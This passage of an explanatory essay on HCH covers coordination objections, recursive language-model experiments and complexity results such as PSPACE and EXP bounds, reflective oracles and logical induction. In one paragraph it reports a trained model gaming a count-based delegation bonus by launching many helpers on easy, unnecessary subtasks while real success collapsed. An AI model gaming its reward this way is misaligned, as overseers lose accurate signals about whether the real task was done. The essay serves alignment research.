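One commenter replied that this makes HCH inefficient but not incapable. Hugh could pass a hard question on unchanged to something like a scientific community, where many teams try different approaches and criticise one another. More than 99% of the effort could go into catching mistakes. Wentworth answered that Hugh would still have to know how to make that effort useful, and that watching the tree at work wouldn't reveal which questions everyone had forgotten to ask. The commenter also conceded that a trained approximation wouldn't have the resources for such elaborate structures. This is a large concession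 under Shimi's second perspective, because only approximations can be built.

Wei Dai, who is sceptical of HCH himself, thought Wentworth too confident for a different reason. He argued that economists' explanations of why organisations are inefficient depend on members having different interests, which copies of one person mostly wouldn't have. Wentworth replied that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in startups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal. Another participant described a group house during the pandemic whose members trusted one another to be honest and still spent hours each week negotiating rules. They saved most of that time by charging a dollar for each one-in-a-million risk of infection. Wei Dai answered that time spent negotiating needn't matter when labour is free. This may be right for HCH, but labour isn't free for any system a company could train.

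Christiano's ten-level guess depends heavily on how much effort coordination takes. One commenter offered a "crackpot" rule that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, based on a few projects, mostly programming, with up to 100 people. By that rule, 1.1 billion people working for a day achieve as much as one person working for 33,333 days, or 91 years, rather than 3 million years. There is no reason to trust the rule at that scale, but no experiment with people comes close to ruling it out.

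### Language models that call themselves

Language models are much easier to copy than people, and by 2024 researchers were building systems in which a model splits a task and delegates the parts to further model calls. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the basic pattern, in which the model opens a separate context for a subproblem, solves it there and returns only the answer. The researchers were trying to make models handle longer and harder tasks, and the comparison with weak HCH is an inference from the similar structure.

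Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store a long prompt in a programming environment instead of feeding it to the model. The model writes code to inspect the text, cut it up and call a model on the pieces. With a maximum depth of 1, those calls go to an ordinary model. With a higher maximum, the called models can make calls of their own. In the GPT-5 runs, the calls went to the smaller GPT-5-mini, so GPT-5 wasn't calling copies of itself.

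| Maximum depth | GPT-5, finding pairs of entries | GPT-5, questions about code | Qwen3-Coder, finding pairs of entries | Qwen3-Coder, questions about code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.1 | 24 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 0 (code, no calls) | 43.9 | 58 | 17.3 | 66 |
| 1 | 58.0 | 62 | 23.1 | 56 |
| 2 | 65.5 | 66 | 19.0 | 54 |
| 3 | 76.0 | 58 | 21.1 | 44 |

Much of the improvement comes from the programming environment, even without delegation. Deeper recursion helps GPT-5 a great deal on the task that requires comparing nearly every pair of entries, but does little for questions about code. It often makes Qwen3-Coder perform worse, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to programming errors that spread to deeper calls.

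Their most relevant result for Wentworth's objection comes from a set of long reasoning problems. GPT-5.2 alone solved 26% of the mathematics problems. When it could delegate but had to work out how to divide the problems itself, it solved 5.6%. With hints about how to divide them, it solved 32%. In chess, it solved 36.6% alone and 93% when it could delegate without hints, so how much trouble dividing a problem causes depends heavily on the subject.

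Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tried a second level of recursion with two other models and found that it mostly made them perform worse. On a task that required sorting and counting many entries, DeepSeek v3.2 scored 42.1% at depth 1 and 33.7% at depth 2. This is weak evidence, because Wang ran each condition once on 20 examples, and the gap amounts to fewer than two examples. The model's 0% score without recursion is misleading, since it had found the answers but gave them in the wrong format. In one failure, DeepSeek at depth 2 was asked for the "magic numbers" hidden in a text and listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are magic numbers in nuclear physics. Someone who had the question but not the text could reasonably give the same answer.

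In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to act at every point of the tree, so the helpers are copies of the model that calls them. Each copy's reward is s + λc, where s is its success at its own task, c is the average success of the copies it called, and λ sets the size of the bonus for delegating well. In a crafting game, they trained a small model on recipes 4 to 6 steps deep and tested it on recipes 7 to 9 steps deep. The recursive version succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 20% for a version trained without delegation. On research questions that required web searches, the figures were 40% and 24%, but the recursive version took about 18 times as long on questions that both versions solved.

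These results count against the view that copies with limited context can't build on one another's work. They count less against Wentworth's argument, because the subtasks were mostly smaller versions of the original task. A recipe also comes already divided into ingredients, unlike a new scientific problem.

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, study the skills involved separately. Telling a small model that it could delegate raised its success rate by between 3 and 4 percentage points on two benchmarks, far less than training did. Adding a reward for delegations that organised a large share of a successful solution made no real difference in the crafting game, but it raised success from 5% to 23% on the hardest problems in a game with interdependent tasks. The model also learned to write criteria for judging a helper's work before the helper began. Criteria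 from a model without this training were unreliable, and the training needed outside verdicts on which attempts had succeeded, which the copies in HCH don't have. Lyu and colleagues tested only one small model on two artificial benchmarks, so the effect sizes may not carry over.

The trained agents are closest to max-HCHᴬ among Christiano's three approximations, with an automatic checker or another model in place of the human evaluator. They don't imitate anyone, so Yudkowsky's argument for the safety of exact imitation doesn't apply to them. The tasks also don't test human judgment, because the final answers can be checked against an answer key and don't depend on anyone's values.

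Gandhi and colleagues ran into one failure that would matter for alignment. When they based the delegation bonus on the number of successful helpers instead of the average success rate, the model learned to launch many helpers on easy, unnecessary subtasks. The helpers did what the model asked, but success on the actual task collapsed. The researchers noticed because the game showed whether the model had crafted the right item. They would have needed another way to detect the failure if the task had been to answer a question about what Hugh ought to do.

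## HCH as a model of computation

Theorists can prove which problems a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve and what resources it needs. Shimi's third perspective is to study HCH in the same way, but a person appears at almost every step of the recursion. Treating the person as a black box doesn't help much, since theorists would still have to specify what the box guarantees. *Epistemology of HCH* suggests that precisely defining words like "cooperative" and "intelligent" is about as hard as formalising good judgment or human values, which is the problem HCH was supposed to help with.

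Shimi gets around this by studying "Oracles Consulting OCO", which replaces Hugh with a program or an oracle of known power and keeps the same rule about consulting copies. The results apply to Hugh only if he can and does carry out the program's instructions.

### Fifteen copies and a formula

One example is the statement "there is an x such that for all y there is a z with (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z)", where each variable is either true or false. The copy at the top asks one copy about the case where x is true and another about the case where x is false. Each of these splits its case on y in the same way, and the four copies below them do the same for z. The eight copies at the bottom have no variables left to fix, so they check the three clauses. The whole tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 copies.

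The copies then pass their answers back up. A copy that fixed z reports "true" if either of its helpers does, because one value of z that works is enough. A copy that fixed y needs both helpers to report "true", and the copy at the top needs only one.

| x | y | Is there a z that works? |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | Yes, z = false |
| true | false | Yes, z = true |
| false | true | Yes, z = false |
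| false | false | No, because "x or y" fails |

When x is true, each value of y has a suitable z, so the statement is true. With 30 variables, the tree would have 31 levels and more than two billion copies, but each copy would still do only a small task.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the question (like n² or n³, but not 2ⁿ), however long it takes. A computer can quickly translate any problem in PSPACE into a formula of this kind. A tree with polynomially many levels, in which each copy does a polynomial amount of work, can therefore decide every problem in PSPACE. It can't decide anything outside PSPACE, because an ordinary computer could work through the tree one branch at a time, storing only the current branch.

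Irving and colleagues proved that debate can also solve any problem in PSPACE when the judge is a polynomial-time program and both debaters play perfectly. In the example, Alice argues that the statement is true and chooses x and z, while Bob chooses y. Alice sets x to true, waits for Bob's y, and sets z to the opposite. The judge checks three clauses and Alice wins. If she had set x to false, Bob would have set y to false and won.

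In debate, the judge follows only one path through a tree that HCH explores in full. This takes far less work on large problems, such as counting the primes below a billion. Alice gives a total for the whole range and one for each half, and Bob picks the half where he says she is lying. After about 30 rounds, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. HCH would divide the range in the same way, but it would need a copy for every number. But debate needs expert players, whereas HCH only needs each copy to do a simple task correctly.

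### What unlimited depth adds

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger proved the PSPACE result for weak HCH in a different way. Each copy receives a snapshot of a Turing machine's entire memory, advances the machine by one step, and passes the new snapshot to another copy. The chain can be exponentially long, but every snapshot must be short enough for a copy to read, so the machine can use only polynomial memory.

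Hubinger (2020), in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, removed this restriction by never writing out the whole memory. EXP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. It contains PSPACE, and most researchers believe it is larger. Hubinger's copies answer two kinds of question:

- What state is the machine in after step i, and what symbol is it reading? A copy finds out by asking for the state, the symbol being read and the symbols on either side after step i − 1.
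- What symbol is j cells away from the machine's reading head after step i? A copy asks about step i − 1, works out which way the head moved, and then asks about the corresponding cell.

The copies asked about step 0 already know the answer. If the machine runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the step numbers have at most 31 digits, so the questions stay short even though the recursion is 2¹⁰⁰ levels deep.

The method is wasteful because the copies can't share their results. Finding the machine's state after ten steps can take nearly 14,000 copies, although there are at most 121 different questions to answer.

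Hubinger's proofs give lower bounds on what HCH can do. By the same measure, strong HCH can solve every problem that a computer can decide, because pointers let a copy work with a memory too large to read.

### When questions circle back

These proofs work because every chain of questions eventually ends. Each question about the formula has fewer variables than the one before, and each question about the machine concerns an earlier step. If a chain can return to an earlier question, the definition of HCH may not determine the answers, as when Hugh repeats whatever answer he gets back.

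A bad pattern of answers could also be hard to detect. cousin_it imagined an HCH that was irrationally convinced that God exists and that nobody could communicate the proof. Every copy who asked would hear this from another copy and pass it on.

cousin_it also asked whether an approximation would find the right pattern. Christiano replied that he "wouldn't count on a method magically finding the answer", so ruling out a bad pattern takes extra work. Training in stages, starting from people's unaided answers, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a copy who is asked question A repeats whatever the machine says about B, and a copy who is asked B repeats whatever it says about A. If the first guesses about A and B agree, they stay the same at every later stage, even if they are wrong. If they disagree, they swap places at each stage and never settle.

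Hubinger's proof for a related proposal, AI safety via market making, is one example of this extra work. In the proof, H accepts an argument only if it settles the question directly or relies on a question one step closer to the end of the computation, so only one set of answers is stable. This condition is easy to check for a Turing machine, but it is much less clear how Hugh would tell whether one moral question is a step closer to being settled than another.

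### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Another approach is to allow circular questions and guarantee that they have consistent answers. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a program M outputs 1 with probability greater than a number p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller, and it may answer at random if the two are equal.

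The oracle's random answers resolve paradoxes. A program can query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then do the opposite of what the answer implies, much like a Hugh who contradicts the machine. In both cases, the only consistent solution is a fair coin flip. The oracle may flip one here because the program's probability of outputting 1 is then exactly one half.

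Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such an oracle always exists, but there can be more than one. They modelled players in a game as programs that use the oracle to predict one another, and found a reflective oracle for every Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone. For example, two drivers choosing a side of the road have three equilibria, each with its own oracle: both keep left, both keep right, or both choose at random. The construction therefore guarantees consistent answers, but someone still has to rule out the bad solutions.

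Nobody can run a full reflective oracle as an ordinary program. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes some of these oracles as "limit computable", meaning that a program's guesses can converge on the oracle's behaviour, but there may be no way to compute how close they are at any given point.

Abram Demski, whose work Shimi uses to illustrate this perspective, thinks that a full reflective oracle is also too powerful to represent a realistic HCH, because it could report the output of any computation, however large. He instead models HCH as a bounded reflective oracle, which limits the running time of each program and the size of the tree of calls, much as Hugh has a few days and might have a fixed number of questions to share among his helpers. In this model, HCH is a computation that starts with a simulated human and consults only more copies of that simulation.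 Conversely, people in HCH could carry out any bounded oracle computation by hand.

The limits have to carry over from one call to the next. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a program that simulates a long computation and, if it runs out of time, asks the oracle about a run of itself with an exponentially larger time allowance. Each run stays within its own allowance, but the chain can complete any computation that eventually halts. In *Bounded Oracle Induction*, the oracle must therefore answer correctly only about programs that stay within a shared time limit and consult it only about programs that do the same, while its answers about other programs can be arbitrary.

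### What logical induction has and HCH lacks

Demski uses this model to compare HCH with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The method runs a market in which programs bet on the statements, and the prices are the probabilities. No efficient program can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited loss. A logical inductor also provably gives its future probabilities more weight than its present ones, so by its own standards it improves as it runs for longer.

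HCH doesn't have these guarantees by default. It consists of one person at one moment, which Demski compares to a single frame of the market's deliberation, so Hugh never gets better at dividing questions. Kusum proves the kind of guarantee HCH lacks for a predictor built with a full reflective oracle. If a rival takes this predictor's forecasts and revises some of them, the rival's total advantage stays within a fixed limit, however many predictions they make. The limit depends on the length of the rival's revision rule. Nobody has proved anything similar for HCH, so a simple correction to its answers might keep improving them indefinitely.

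Demski suggests that we might restore some of this trust by assuming that humans, through deliberation, eventually notice and correct any Dutch book against HCH that an efficient program could find. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for whoever accepts it. Suppose HCH gives a conjecture a 60% chance of being true and, in answer to another question, gives it a 60% chance of being false. Someone could then sell HCH two bets for 60 cents each, one that pays a dollar if the conjecture is true and one that pays a dollar if it is false. HCH would spend $1.20 and get back $1 either way. Demski says it would be very interesting if this assumption were enough to guarantee trust, but he doesn't prove that it is.

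The word "eventually" is a problem because Hugh never gets older in HCH. The assumption makes more sense for a series of HCHs, each built around a Hugh who has learned from the previous one's mistakes. Even then, avoiding Dutch books only makes the answers consistent. HCH could give a false moral claim a 90% chance of being true and a 10% chance of being false without those two probabilities allowing a Dutch book.

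Logical induction has its own risks as a model for HCH. It improves by trial and error, and someone replied to Demski that programs with their own goals could gain influence by betting well, then misuse it before the market corrected them. Deliberation at least starts from Hugh's preferences, though it isn't guaranteed to work. *Bounded Oracle Induction* rebuilds the market using a bounded reflective oracle and states that no trader within the time limit can exploit it. But whether this version keeps all of logical induction's useful properties depends on a conjecture.

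### A theorem about recursive language models

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (March 2026), Yang, Srebro and Li study language models that call themselves, solving each subtask in a fresh context. They prove that every computable problem can be divided recursively so that each context is exponentially smaller than the one an ordinary model would need. If a computation takes T steps, a context only has to hold the original question and an amount of extra text proportional to log T.

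One of their proofs uses much the same idea as Hubinger's. Each context keeps track of a time step and a position in a Turing machine's memory, and other calls supply the remaining details. With contexts of polynomial length, an ordinary model can solve only problems in P, those that computers can solve in polynomial time, while a recursive model can solve problems in EXP. But if recursion can go only a fixed number of levels deep, the model is no more powerful than one that works in a single context and periodically summarises its notes.

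Yang and colleagues also prove an upper limit, which Hubinger's posts don't provide. No recursive system with the same limit on each context can do more, even if it manages its calls in a more elaborate way. The same reasoning applies to weak HCH if H is a deterministic polynomial-time program, every question has at most polynomial length, and circular questions count as unanswered. There are then only exponentially many possible questions, so an ordinary computer could tabulate all the answers in exponential time.

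The theorem limits how much text a model has to read at once, but not the total amount of work. The recursion may have to be exponentially deep, and without stored answers the model may solve the same subtask repeatedly.

### What the proofs assume about people

A commenter on Hubinger's first post was concerned that, if physical machines can't solve problems outside P in practice, nobody can build a system that reaches the ideal behaviour described in the proofs. Safety arguments that rely on that ideal would then not establish that a real system is safe. Another commenter agreed that trained models wouldn't be optimal but still found it useful to know what would happen if they were. He also pointed out that complexity classes describe people poorly. He can solve small instances of problems that are hard in general, but he can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem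 is in P.

The proofs also give H a strategy that someone else has worked out. Hubinger proves that a suitable strategy exists for each problem in the class by constructing it from a Turing machine that already solves the problem. If Hugh wants to know how to govern a powerful AI system, nobody can give him such a machine. He has to find a useful way to divide the question himself, and the theorems don't establish whether he would.

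Trained models face a similar difficulty. Yang and colleagues taught a small model to analyse Go positions on a 4×4 board by showing it search records from an exact solver, so it didn't have to discover how to divide the problem. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that a model able to represent the right recursive rule can still learn a shortcut that fits the training data but fails elsewhere.

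Another assumption is that every copy reports honestly. In the 15-copy example, the copy who checks x = true, y = true and z = false should report "true". If he reports "false" instead, the copy above him concludes that no z works. The error passes up through the tree, and the copy at the top declares a true statement false, even though every other copy followed the instructions.
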